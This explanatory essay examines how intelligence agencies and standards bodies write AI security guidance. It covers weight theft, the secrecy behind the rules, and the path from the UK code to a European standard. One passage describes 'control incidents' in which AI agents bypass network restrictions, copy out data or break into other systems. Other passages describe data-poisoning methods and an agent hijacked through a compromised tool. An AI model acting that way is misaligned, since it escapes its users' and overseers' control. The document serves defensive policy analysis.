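# Intelligence-agency security guidance for AI systems and the limits of public consensus standards

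## Who writes security rules for AI, and what secrecy and consensus each demand

Security rules for artificial intelligence set out how to protect AI systems from theft, tampering and misuse. Intelligence agencies and standards committees write most of them. The agencies publish advice that rests partly on what they learn by spying, some of which they must keep secret. The committees bring together engineers from companies, universities and governments to publish specifications that they have debated in the open, using only information that someone is willing to make public. Anyone defending an AI system against a foreign intelligence service therefore has reason to ask how much of the agencies' knowledge reaches the rules, and how an outsider could check it when it does.

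### The agencies and their two jobs

The largest of these agencies is the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications (known as signals intelligence) and protects the US government's secret systems. Britain's equivalent is GCHQ, whose National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has advised companies and the public since 2016. Australia, Canada and New Zealand also have a cyber centre inside a signals-intelligence agency. The five countries have shared intercepted material for decades as the "Five Eyes". All four foreign centres joined the NSA's AI centre in issuing its first guidance, which covered deploying AI systems (NSA, 2024). So did two US agencies outside signals intelligence, the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency for network defence. The NSA has since published joint papers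 on the data used to train AI systems (May 2025) and on AI in industrial control systems (December 2025).

Intelligence agencies have long combined attack and defence. When Britain set up the Government Code and Cypher School, GCHQ's forerunner, in 1919, its public task was to advise departments on the security of their codes, and its secret task was to study the codes of foreign powers. The reasoning has not changed much since. Making and breaking codes rely on the same mathematics, and people who break into systems know which defences slow intruders down. In the United States, the director of the NSA also commands US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force. Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023) describes the combined post as covering cyber defence, cyber offence and signals intelligence.

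The NSA's dual role in offence and defence creates a conflict of interest. A flaw that lets the agency into a foreign ministry's servers may well exist in the same product in American hospitals, and telling the manufacturer protects the hospitals but ends the NSA's access. US officials weigh such cases one at a time under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017, but they do not normally publish the individual decisions. In December 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama proposed moving the NSA's defensive arm into a separate agency. The NSA instead sought to combine offence and defence through "NSA21", a restructuring of about a decade ago that current and former officials consider a failure, according to Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*.

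Gen. Joshua Rudd, who now holds both posts, told NSA staff in September 2026 of another reorganisation, which replaces the agency's directorates with five "mission centres" for China, cybersecurity, artificial intelligence, combat support and global intelligence. Matishak's sources expected the agency's elite hackers, Tailored Access Operations, to join the global intelligence centre. That would put them in a different centre from the cybersecurity and AI staff, though all of them would still answer to Rudd.

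### An AI centre under two names

The NSA founded its Artificial Intelligence Security Center in September 2023 inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which deals with private companies. The trade publication Breaking Defense reported that Gen. Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, said the new centre would become the focal point for "leveraging foreign intelligence insights" and for contributing to guidelines and evaluation methods for AI security. The NSA thus promised from the start that secret knowledge would inform its AI security advice. The centre repeats that promise on its web page, NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, where it offers "a hacker mindset to defense" and "extensive threat insights", though such insights seldom come with a citation.

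The new name on that page dates from October 2026. On 29 September, President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The change applies to letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, but not to old rules, contracts and grants (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The website menu shown with an NSA (2026) announcement of 1 October still listed the Artificial Intelligence Security Center, but by 20 October the agency was publishing under the new name.

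The order defines "super intelligence" as US law already defines artificial intelligence, roughly as any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. AI researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond the human, so US agency papers from October 2026 onward need careful reading. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both the old and new terms on the websites of the State and Energy departments. At NIST, the US standards institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

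The renaming is separate from the reorganisation into mission centres. In September, Matishak wrote that it was unclear what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the AI centre's parent. In early November, Intelligence Online's *En parallèle de sa réorganisation, la NSA relance ses embauches* (2026) still described a reorganisation in progress.

### Guidance, standards and requirements

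Agency guidance is security advice, usually voluntary, that an intelligence or cyber agency issues on its own authority. On 20 October 2026 the NSA (2026), with CAISSI, CISA and others, released ten practices for handling "control incidents" while developers train and test AI models. In a control incident, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with some independence) does something with real consequences that its user did not intend, such as bypassing network restrictions, copying out sensitive data or exploiting a flaw to get into another system. The agencies "strongly encourage" every organisation that uses AI to adopt the practices, but they cannot require most readers to do so. The agencies answer for the text themselves, so the document is not a consensus standard, even though NIST is one of its authors.

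A consensus standard is a published specification that an open committee has agreed on under rules for participation, comment and objection. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary standard from December 2023 that describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems, including their security. It came from a joint committee of two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, in which national delegations vote. Approval requires two-thirds of the participating members' votes, with no more than a quarter of all votes against.

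A requirement is a measure that a law, contract or certification scheme obliges someone to meet. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The US government has so far preferred persuasion. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 commits it to protecting American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries" (Federal Register, 2026), but the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, reads the order's cybersecurity provisions as an expansion of voluntary oversight that stops short of licensing.

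Some security rules from the NSA and related bodies are binding, but they cover only National Security Systems, the government systems that carry classified or military information. For example, a Committee on National Security Systems policy that the NSA is helping to carry out requires every new commercial system of this sort to support quantum-resistant encryption from 2027. An AI company that sells nothing to the military does not have to follow this policy.

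Voluntary guidance can become binding without any change to its text. If a procurement contract includes ten voluntary practices, the supplier has to follow them. When a law sets a vague duty, such as "adequate" protection, companies look for a standard that defines it. It then matters a good deal who sat on the committee that wrote the standard and what they knew.

### What consensus demands

American federal agencies take their definition from Circular A-119 of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office. In its 2016 revision the circular lists five attributes of a body that makes voluntary consensus standards:

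- openness, so that interested parties can take part without discrimination;
- balance, so that no single interest dominates;
- due process, which includes notice of meetings, time to study drafts and access to other participants' objections;
- an appeals process;
- consensus, which the circular defines as "general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity", with fair and open consideration of comments and objections.

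A company can lose the argument under these rules. The committee cannot refuse it a hearing.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a parallel list of six principles for making international standards, which its committee on technical barriers to trade agreed in 2000. WTO members must generally base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so it matters which documents count as international standards. Transparency means interested parties in every member country can see the work programme and the drafts and have time to comment in writing. Openness means the relevant bodies of all WTO members can join without discrimination. The other principles are impartiality and consensus; effectiveness and relevance, so that a standard answers a real need; coherence, so that standards bodies do not duplicate or contradict one another; and a development dimension,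 so that poorer countries can take part in practice.

NIST's process falls somewhere between those of intelligence agencies and consensus standards bodies. It publishes drafts of its security documents and takes comments from anyone, but it makes the final decision itself.

### What secrecy demands

Governments classify information by the harm its release would do. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, set three levels for the United States. Information is Confidential if its disclosure could damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. How an agency learned a fact, which officials call "sources and methods", is often more sensitive than the fact itself.

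Suppose the NSA reads the messages of a foreign hacking unit and learns that the unit enters data centres through one maker's maintenance port. A public notice to disable that port would be sound advice, but the hacking unit would read it too, wonder how the Americans knew, and change the way it communicates. The NSA would have lost its continuing access to the unit's plans for the sake of one repair. If the agency used the same port against its own targets, it would also have tradecraft to protect, meaning the methods by which a state's services break into, copy from or spy on a target.

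The American government grants access to classified material person by person. An official or contractor must pass a background investigation, sign a non-disclosure agreement and need the particular information for a task. A company that wants to keep classified papers also needs a clearance for its premises. Foreign citizens can rarely get access, which is awkward for AI laboratories because they recruit from all over the world.

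Agencies can still share what they know if they first remove or disguise its origin. Officials call the result a sanitised release. In a famous case from 1917, British codebreakers read a telegram in which the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. Publishing it would have revealed to Berlin that its codes were broken, so the British obtained a second copy from the telegraph office in Mexico City, and the Germans looked for a leak there. Sanitising works well for a fact like that one, which matters even to readers who don't know how it was obtained. A technical recommendation is harder to sanitise because engineers want to know why they should spend money on it, and the reason may be what the agency needs to keep secret.

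Telling an open standards committee a secret means telling the states that the secret is supposed to protect people from. China and Russia are both members of the WTO, and the Chinese and American national bodies both vote in the committee that produced ISO/IEC 42001. Even sharing material far less sensitive than intelligence has required a change to American law. In 2020 the US Commerce Department had to write an exception to its export controls so that American engineers could keep sharing technology with the Chinese company Huawei in standards work. Admitting only people vetted by one government would not help, because the committee would then fail both the circular's test of openness and the WTO's.

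An agency's delegate can still attend and propose a measure. But if another member objects that the measure is expensive and asks what attack it stops, the delegate cannot answer because the reason is secret. The committee must then drop the proposal or take it on trust, which produces a public rule that almost nobody can judge. A government can also write a secret rule that only approved people can read, or attach a classified annex to a public document. Both options keep the measure and its reasoning together, but most defenders cannot see them.

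### What a state would steal

Much of the concern about state attackers in AI centres on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model, given suitable hardware. A company that keeps its weights private is therefore protecting something very expensive to produce but easy to copy. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released openly in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Producing them took roughly 31 million hours of work by Nvidia's H100 processors. At an assumed rent of two dollars an hour, that comes to more than 60 million dollars before salaries and failed experiments.

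Besides saving money, a thief who has the weights can run the model where the developer cannot monitor it, retrain it to drop its refusals, and take as long as needed to search it for weaknesses in the systems that other people have built on it. The developer cannot recall a stolen model, whereas it could change a stolen password.

There is good public evidence that rivals have a motive to steal model weights. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that China-based companies were running "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" against American AI firms. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, which requires access only to the second model's outputs. The warning therefore does not show that anyone has taken weights, but it does show rivals going to great lengths to get part of what the weights would give them in full. Gen. Timothy Haugh, Nakasone's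 successor at the NSA, had already said in 2024 that the AI centre could add value by helping to protect intellectual property. The 315th Airlift Wing, a US Air Force Reserve unit, carried his remarks on its website.

A state-level attacker has the money and staff of a national intelligence service. It can spend years on a single target and recruit an employee if it can't break in through the network. The research institute RAND defines five security levels for AI companies, and the highest is meant for defending against the most capable of these attackers. Intelligence agencies should have the most information to share about those same attackers.

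### The argument for a secret contribution

One could argue from these facts that open consensus cannot by itself produce adequate security rules for AI. The argument has four premises, and each is open to doubt.

1. Intelligence agencies know attack methods that others do not. Against this, the companies that run cloud services and investigate break-ins also meet state attackers at first hand, so the agencies' lead may be small or short-lived.
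2. Some of that knowledge changes what a defender should do. Yet for a defender who already follows the best public advice, a secret threat briefing may only add urgency to the same list of measures.
3. Consensus needs published text and reasons that members can debate. Committees do, however, accept a good deal on the word of members they trust, and they can adopt a measure for a public reason that differs from the agency's private one.
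4. Publication would help attackers or expose sources. But a bare measure may give away little about how an agency came to recommend it, and the attackers it concerns may know the method already because it is theirs.

If all four premises hold, open standards will lack some protections needed against state-level attackers, and the missing knowledge will have to reach defenders by another route, if at all. If the second fails, the agencies may have real, well-kept secrets that make little difference to anyone's defences. That premise is also the hardest to check from outside, because checking it means comparing the secret list of measures with the public one, and the people who can do this are generally not free to publish what they find. Encryption is an older field than AI security, and some of its secrets have since become public.

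## The joint guidance on deploying AI systems securely

The NSA's AI centre issued its first guidance, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, on 15 April 2024, about seven months after the centre was founded. The centre wrote the eleven-page information sheet with CISA, the FBI and the cyber centres of the other Five Eyes countries. Its marking lets anyone share it. The centre had promised to bring insights from foreign intelligence to AI security, so its first sheet is a reasonable place to look for them.

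### Who the sheet is for

The seven agencies wrote the guidance for organisations that run an AI system somebody else built, either on their own premises or in a private cloud (computing capacity reserved for one customer). They call it "most applicable" to such organisations, "especially those in high-threat, high-value environments". It does not cover organisations that only use AI deployed by others. It would apply to a hospital that runs a downloaded model in its own server room, but not to a law firm that uses a commercial chatbot, because the firm controls none of the machines that the measures protect.

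This definition also means that the guidance is only partly addressed to the companies with the most valuable weights. Leading AI laboratories run models they developed themselves, and the agencies refer readers to an earlier document, from 2023, for guidance on design and development. The sheet is therefore largely about protecting a copy of someone else's model. If anybody can download that model's weights, as with Llama 3.1, the original weights are not secret. The operator instead needs to protect whatever it has added through further training, along with the logs of what its staff have asked.

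### Securing the surroundings, the model and the daily running

The sheet has three parts. The first covers the computers and networks around the model. The agencies first recommend that whoever is responsible for the organisation's cybersecurity also be responsible for the AI system. They also recommend that the operator require the system's main developer to supply a threat model, a written account of who might attack the system, how, and with what effect. The operator's staff then choose protections to match. The agencies cite two public checklists to help with threat models, both from OWASP, a volunteer community that works on software security. This leaves the job of describing attackers to a software company, which may know much less about foreign intelligence services than the agencies do.

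The agencies recommend protecting the weights with an access control system that admits only a few privileged users, under "two-person control" and "two-person integrity". Both terms mean that nobody can reach the weights alone, so a thief would need two corrupt insiders or control of two people's accounts.

The operator should also encrypt the stored weights and keep the decryption keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that decrypts on demand without releasing the keys. Someone who steals the disks then can't read the weights. However, the processors need the decrypted weights in memory to run the model, so other controls have to protect that copy.

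Most of the remaining advice in the first part would apply to any company network. Staff should run the model inside a container or virtual machine, which isolates it from other software, and set firewalls to allow only approved traffic. They should install the hardware makers' updates, including those for graphics processors, and log in with a second factor that a fake website cannot capture. The agencies also advise assuming that an intruder is already inside the network, an approach known as "zero trust", and keeping a way to cut every incoming connection to the model in an emergency.

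The second part concerns the model, which the agencies regard as software of uncertain origin. Operators should first place a new model in a separate development zone, where staff inspect it and scan it for malicious code. They should also check digital signatures and hashes. A hash is a short value computed from a file. It changes if any part of the file changes, so a matching hash confirms that the file is the one the developer released. Operators should keep encrypted copies of each release in a tamper-proof archive and store the keys elsewhere.

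Once the model is running, the operator should log its inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, and watch for unauthorised changes to its settings and attempts to extract data through repeated queries.

Three further measures in this part are specific to weights. Programming interfaces should return only the data that a task needs. The hardware that stores the weights should have its own protections, "as feasible". The operator should "aggressively isolate" the weights in a protected vault, a hardware security module or a "highly restricted zone", a separate enclave of the network. The guidance cites a Canadian government publication on network zones for this advice. Hardware security modules are built to hold cryptographic keys, which are tiny, so the vault or the enclave is the realistic choice for a model of several hundred gigabytes.

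The third part of the guidance covers operation and maintenance. Administrators should work from dedicated computers, backups should be impossible to alter, and staff should irretrievably delete leftover keys and training copies. After every change of model, the operator should run a full evaluation before putting the system back into service.

The agencies also recommend hiring outside experts to audit the system and try to break into it before it goes live. These penetration tests are the closest thing to an independent check in the sheet. The agencies do not specify who is qualified to run one, how long it should last, or whether the testers should imitate a thief or a foreign intelligence service. The works they cite in support include a university paper whose title suggests such testing may be "security theater".

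### A public minimum for high-threat places

Many of the measures have a code beside them for one of the Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a minimum set of practices that CISA and NIST recommend to all organisations, regardless of sector. CISA and NIST drew the goals from existing public frameworks. According to the NSA sheet, the goals protect against "the most common and impactful threats". The sheet cites fifteen of them, including those on log collection, backups and basic training.

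This does not suit the stated audience, because a minimum for all organisations has to be within reach of a small water utility and is unlikely to be enough for a high-value target that a foreign service has singled out. In places the agencies ask for more than the goal they cite. For instance, the code beside two-person control belongs to a goal on separating administrators' accounts from ordinary ones, which an operator could meet with a single administrator who has two logins. Nothing in the sheet indicates that the measure is stricter than the goal, and a reader in a hurry could easily take the goal as sufficient.

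The works cited are also public. Eleven of the nineteen come from government bodies. The others include Google's security framework, a code repository run by the AI company Hugging Face and a consultancy's blog post about attacking AI. None of the nineteen depends on intelligence reporting, though a public document that drew on such reporting could hardly cite it.

The sheet also lacks what an engineer would need to judge whether a defence is good enough. The agencies write of "malicious actors" and "advanced malicious actors" without ranking them or saying what each can do. The sheet sets no numerical limits, for example on how many people may have access to the weights, how quickly staff should notice an intrusion, or how much data may leave the enclave in an hour. It includes no test that a third party could repeat, and no pass mark. After a change of model, the operator should confirm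 that the results fall "within acceptable limits", but the operator decides what is acceptable. The sheet also qualifies its advice to scan models with AI-specific tools by adding "if and when available". Two companies could both truthfully claim to follow the sheet and have very different defences, and a customer who wanted to put it into a contract would have to supply the numbers.

Secrecy may not be the reason the guidance omits details such as key lengths, response times and staffing rules, since other security documents routinely publish them. The agencies wrote for many kinds of organisation in several countries while the technology was changing quickly, and they say readers should adapt the measures to their own "use cases and threat profiles". Guidance that broad leaves out specific numbers whether or not the agencies have classified knowledge. Readers therefore cannot tell whether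 the agencies left a gap because nobody knew the answer or because they could not publish it.

### Traces of state tradecraft

The guidance covers a few threats that a company worried about ransomware would not think of. For hardware that stores model weights, the agencies recommend protection against "emanation or side channel techniques". Working electronics give off radio waves and draw varying amounts of power, and someone with the right equipment can sometimes use these signals to work out what a machine is processing. Governments have protected cipher machines against this for decades, and the detailed American emission limits, known as TEMPEST, remain classified.

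The agencies give the subject half a sentence, with no performance goal or cited source, unlike the advice on isolating weights that follows. They do not say which equipment leaks, how far the signals travel, how much shielding is enough, or whether anyone has tried the technique on AI processors.

Some arithmetic shows why those details matter. If a server leaked one readable bit per second, a 256-bit decryption key would leak out in a little over four minutes, while the 810 gigabytes of the largest Llama 3.1 model would take about 200,000 years. At that rate, an operator with a limited budget should shield the machine that handles the keys and worry far less about the rest. Faster leaks would shorten both times, and an attacker might want only part of a model, or the text of a conversation. The agencies may well have better figures, but the public sheet doesn't include them, so operators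 have to guess.

The guidance also uses the terms "two-person control" and "two-person integrity", which come from the military handling of nuclear weapons and cipher keys. The advice to disable any communication hardware that a server does not need would make sense to someone who has seen an attacker use a forgotten wireless chip. The agencies begin their closing list of important measures with repeated searches for signs of compromise on every device with privileged access, which is advice for people who expect an intruder to stay hidden for months.

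These lines are weak evidence that the guidance draws on secret knowledge. Academic researchers have published on side channels since the 1990s, and a well-read engineer with no clearance could have written every line. The words on emanations may reflect a particular piece of intelligence or the habits of people who work in shielded buildings. Even if there was a secret reason for them, the public rule is so brief that a reader can do little with it.

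The agencies are sometimes more open about attackers than they are in this guidance. The NSA's public list of guidance includes an August 2026 advisory on an active threat to a named series of Siemens industrial controllers, and an October 2026 advisory on the hacking tools of groups linked to the Chinese government. In April 2024, the NSA may have had little to report about attacks on deployed AI systems, or little that it could make safe to publish.

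### A defence supplier with a model in its server room

The agencies wrote their advice for organizations such as a hypothetical 300-person company that makes guidance parts for missiles. The company has licensed a model from an outside developer, trained it further on its own design files, and runs it on processors in its office. Engineers use it to search old test reports and draft new ones. The retrained weights may now hold traces of the designs.

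Suppose first that a criminal gang wants a ransom. It sends an engineer a link to a fake login page, but the company's second login factor does not work there. It tries a known server flaw, but staff patched it last month. If it gets into one laptop, firewalls that pass only approved traffic make it hard to reach the model. If it encrypts files anyway, the company restores them from backups that the gang could not alter. If the gang posts a malicious model file on a public download site and the company downloads it, the file goes to the inspection zone, where a scanner may catch it. An employee who hopes to sell the weights cannot take them without an accomplice.

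Each of these controls will sometimes fail, but together they make a company much harder to attack. Gangs choose their victims largely by how much time and money an attack would take, so they may attack someone else instead.

A foreign intelligence service that wants these particular designs can't get them from another victim, so it will spend more money and wait longer to get them. The sheet leaves several questions open in that case.

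A matching hash shows that the company received the model the developer released, but the hash would still match if the intruder had tampered with the model before release. The type of scanner the agencies recommend looks for malicious code, but a hidden behaviour can be stored in the weights without any suspicious code.

The agencies suggest watching for "high frequency or repetitive inputs". This monitoring might miss a slow theft, because an attacker with an engineer's stolen account could send the model a few varied questions a day, at an engineer's usual pace, for a year.

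The agencies give the company little help in deciding how far to trust its two people. They recommend software that looks for unusual behaviour by staff, but give no advice on vetting, or on what to do when a foreign service has leverage over an administrator's family. They also mention emanations in one line, but don't say whether a server room that shares a wall with a public car park is a problem.

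The largest gap comes before any of these, when the company has to weigh the advice against its own threat profile. To do that, it needs to know whether a foreign service is interested in it, which one, and how that service usually gets in. The NSA may know this, but the company mostly does not and cannot learn it from the sheet.

American defence suppliers can seek further help from the NSA. The sheet ends with an NSA email address for them, and the agency also points defence contractors to free security services. The NSA restricts some of its guidance to holders of a military access card, who include certain contractors' staff. It names five restricted titles as examples, one of which is an official-use version of a public sheet on website certificates. None of the five is about AI, though the NSA mentions that there are others. A supplier may therefore be able to get a fuller answer in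 private, which a hospital running the same model on the same hardware is unlikely to get.

### The wider group that wrote the 2023 guidelines

The April 2024 sheet expands on two chapters of NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, published in November 2023. Twenty-three agencies from 18 countries put their names to the guidelines, including the NSA, Nigeria's IT development agency and South Korea's National Intelligence Service. Seventeen outside organisations contributed, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and RAND. The participation resembles that of a standards committee, but the text records no procedure for comments, objections or appeals, so the guidelines remain agency guidance.

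The guidelines cover the design, development, deployment and operation of AI systems. Most of the advice is written in the second person and describes what a well-run provider already does. Providers should take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain, because those users seldom know enough to judge an AI component themselves. The agencies list two established public documents as close models, the NCSC's own advice on secure software and a NIST framework on the same subject, and their further reading includes several ISO standards.

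The 2023 text gives little guidance on theft of weights. It advises providers to apply "standard cyber security best practices", put controls on the model's query interface, and publish hashes of the model files as soon as training ends. Two-person control, hardware security modules, the isolated enclave and emanations first appear in the 2024 sheet.

The advice on weights became more exacting as the number of agencies writing it fell from 23 to seven, five of which are part of the Five Eyes' signals-intelligence agencies. A small, trusted group could have put more of what it knows on paper, but the narrower subject explains the change about as well, since a document devoted to deployment has more room for detail on storage. The NCSC guidelines include nearly the same caveat about threat profiles, so they leave the reader with the same question.

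### Later guidance and the source of its details

The agencies published on the subject four more times between May 2025 and September 2026. The later documents are longer or more specialised, and readers can usually identify the source of any precise details.

The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) covers the data used to train and run AI. It comes from the same agencies as the 2024 sheet, except Canada's, and its intended readers include defence suppliers and the owners of National Security Systems. It explains two ways to poison a training set, which means planting false or malicious material in it.

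One poisoning method works because many large image collections are only lists of web addresses. When some of those addresses expire, an attacker can buy them and put up different pictures, so that anyone who then downloads the collection gets something other than what its curator saw. In many cases about $1,000 would buy enough addresses to have an effect, and for one collection, COYO-700M, $60 would be enough. The other method exploits Wikipedia, which releases copies of its text twice a month at known times. An attacker who makes false edits just before a copy is made can get them into it before volunteers correct them. By one estimate, this could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia.

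The agencies suggest that a curator publish a hash of each picture so that a buyer can detect a swap. They also suggest that Wikipedia copy its pages in random order, or freeze edits until reviewers have checked them. Material gathered from the open web has no trusted original to compare with, so the agencies suggest accepting a picture and caption only if the pair appears on many separate sites.

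These are the most concrete threats in this line of guidance, and the agencies took the figures from research published in 2023. The sheet's most easily checked requirement also comes from a public source. Devices that store AI data should comply with FIPS 140-3, a NIST standard for encryption equipment. Accredited laboratories test products against the standard, and a government programme certifies those that pass.

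Where the agencies rely on judgement, their advice works better against a clumsy attacker than a patient one. A model's performance can decline because the world has changed since its training, known as data drift, or because someone is tampering with it. The NSA sheet suggests that slow change is more likely to be drift and sudden change is more likely to be an attack. A state-level attacker who knows this rule of thumb can get around it by making changes slowly. The agencies partly acknowledge this problem elsewhere in the sheet, where they note that subtle edits that look valid to human reviewers are harder to defend against. They also ask model providers to certify that their training data contained nothing known to be compromised, while admitting that nobody can yet prescribe precise methods for filtering data on that scale.

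CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is for operators of dams, power stations and similar industrial sites. Nine agencies wrote it, with Germany and the Netherlands joining the earlier group. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" at these sites because such models can be unreliable and invent facts, which any user could confirm.

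They also recommend that a plant send its data out to an AI system for analysis, so that the system has no standing route back into the controls. This rule is useful even when the operator doesn't know who the attacker is. An operator can check that it's being followed by looking at which way the connections run.

The guidance on AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), is more open about what is not known. Australia led the work, and the NSA (2026), a co-author, announced it on 30 April 2026. In it, six agencies tell organisations to give agents only low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive.

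They illustrate the danger with invented cases. In one, a company lets an agent approve purchases and gives it broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent relies on and gains the agent's powers. The attacker can alter contracts and approve payments, and the records show only the trusted agent's activity.

The agencies describe threat intelligence about such systems as "still evolving" and relevant standards as immature. They name two public catalogues of attacks, one from OWASP and one called ATLAS from the non-profit research organisation MITRE, and warn that these may miss attacks specific to agents. They ask security staff to work with AI developers and governments to compile the missing information. If the agencies had extensive private knowledge of attacks on agents, they would probably have written in a different tone, or included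 at least some measures without an obvious public source. Perhaps they have such knowledge and left it out. Still, the passage appears to support the doubt about whether they know much that the companies do not, at least for this newest kind of system.

The NSA's *Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene* (2026) makes the strongest claim to inside experience. The NSA wrote it alone, mainly for the military, defence suppliers and the owners of National Security Systems, and released it on 3 September (NSA, 2026). It covers ordinary networks, including those that face intruders who use AI to work faster.

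According to the guide, the measures draw on the NSA's own defensive operations, and the agency has "validated" them against AI-generated attack plans. The main text does not give the number of plans, the share that the measures stopped or the cases in which they failed, so readers cannot check the result.

The experience produced a familiar list, ordered by priority. The first of its four tiers contains nine activities, among them making an inventory of the network, patching, adding a second login factor and removing unneeded connections. The NSA's teams attack friendly networks with permission, review their defences, and hunt for intruders already inside. The agency reports that these teams keep finding the same faults: unchanged default settings, networks without internal barriers, and too little monitoring.

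The NSA guide is evidence on whether secret knowledge changes what a defender should do. The NSA sees more networks under attack by states than almost anyone, and the defences it ranks as most effective against such attackers can be found in any textbook. Its knowledge informs the order in which it ranks them. For the many organisations that have not yet adopted these measures, the ranking may be all they need. The missile-parts company has already adopted them, so the guide mainly adds a caution that they "do not cover every possible attack vector".

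NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the voluntary October practices for control incidents, also draws on public work. NIST's AI centre, the NSA and CISA wrote the practices and mapped them throughout to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework.

### Whether anyone follows the advice

There is no good public evidence of how many organisations have adopted the 2024 sheet. The accompanying CISA notice, *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely*, "encourages" operators to apply the guidance "as applicable". CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) used the same verb about the data sheet. CISA did not ask organisations to report back in either notice, and without reports or a pass mark it would be hard to say what counted as adoption.

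The documents do circulate among agencies and industry groups. The WaterISAC's *NSA Releases Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene to Counter AI-Enhanced Targeting* (2026) brought the September guide to American water utilities a week after its release. The agencies also cite one another's work. The data sheet builds on the 2024 guidance, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre lists it among the resources for people deploying agents. Neither the circulation nor the citations show whether anyone has put model weights under two-person control.

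The available evidence suggests that many organisations still lack basic security. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), published in November by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes a February attack in which an unskilled intruder used commercial AI services and stolen passwords to compromise several devices that had weak passwords and no second login factor. GAO still lists better use of fundamental practices among the options for policymakers, and several of the experts it consulted named insufficient data sharing as a main challenge.

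Organisations that do not use a second login factor would gain more from following the public advice than from learning any secret. The experts' complaint about sharing will matter more to defenders who have followed that advice and still do not know what threats they face. The 2024 sheet does not require either group to act. British officials turned their own advice into a government code of practice, then took it to a standards body.

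## How British agency advice became a European standard

British officials took just over two years to turn the NCSC's 2023 guidelines into a European standard. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), an ordinary ministry, rewrote the advice as a government code of practice. It then submitted the code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), one of three bodies the European Union recognises as setting European standards. ETSI's final text matches the British code almost word for word.

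### From guidelines to standard

DSIT consulted on a draft code between May and August 2024. Each of the draft's twelve principles had the support of between 83% and 90% of respondents, according to UKAuthority's *DSIT publishes code of practice for cyber security of AI*. DSIT published the final version, the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), on 31 January 2025 with thirteen principles. The last, on disposing of data and models, belongs to an end-of-life phase that the NCSC's four-part guidelines lacked. The code is voluntary, but it follows the standards bodies' convention of using "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

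DSIT intended from the start to take its code to a standards body. In the *AI cyber security code of practice* (2025), it promised to submit the code to ETSI "in close collaboration with NCSC" and then update the British text to mirror ETSI's. The NCSC left the lead to DSIT. Its slides on the project, *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, describe it as a technical authority, not a policy department or regulator.

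ETSI's committee on securing AI finished its first version, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), on 15 April 2025, less than eleven weeks after the code appeared. As a technical specification (TS 104 223), it needed approval only from the committee that drafted it. In May the committee added the *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which gives examples of how to meet each provision.

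ETSI then put the text through the longer procedure for a European standard. National standards bodies consulted and voted on it from 8 September to 8 December 2025, and ETSI adopted it the day the vote closed. The result, EN 304 223, has the same title as the specification, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the new standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

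### What changed in the text

The British code and the European standard each have 72 numbered provisions under thirteen principles. In both, 49 provisions are requirements, which contain a "shall", and the other 23 are recommendations, which contain only a "should". ETSI did not change any provision from one type to the other.

Most of the committee's edits were routine. It related the code's "developers" and "system operators" to roles in the EU's AI Act, changed "UK consumers" to "consumers" and removed documents by Deloitte and Microsoft from the references. It also added two cross-references that appear to be swapped, a harmless error that remained after a three-month public enquiry. A provision on protecting training data refers readers to the supply-chain clause for details on securing data, and the next provision refers them to the infrastructure clause for open-source software, which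 that clause never mentions.

A more important edit changed the status of 21 outside documents. The April specification listed them as normative references, which readers need in order to apply it. They included the NCSC guidelines, OpenAI's policy for handling dangerous model capabilities, and both the draft and finished versions of a NIST framework. The European standard lists all 21 as background reading that is not needed for conformance. This makes the standard easier to audit, because no one has to work out what conforming to an OpenAI policy would mean, but it also leaves the agencies' own guidance optional.

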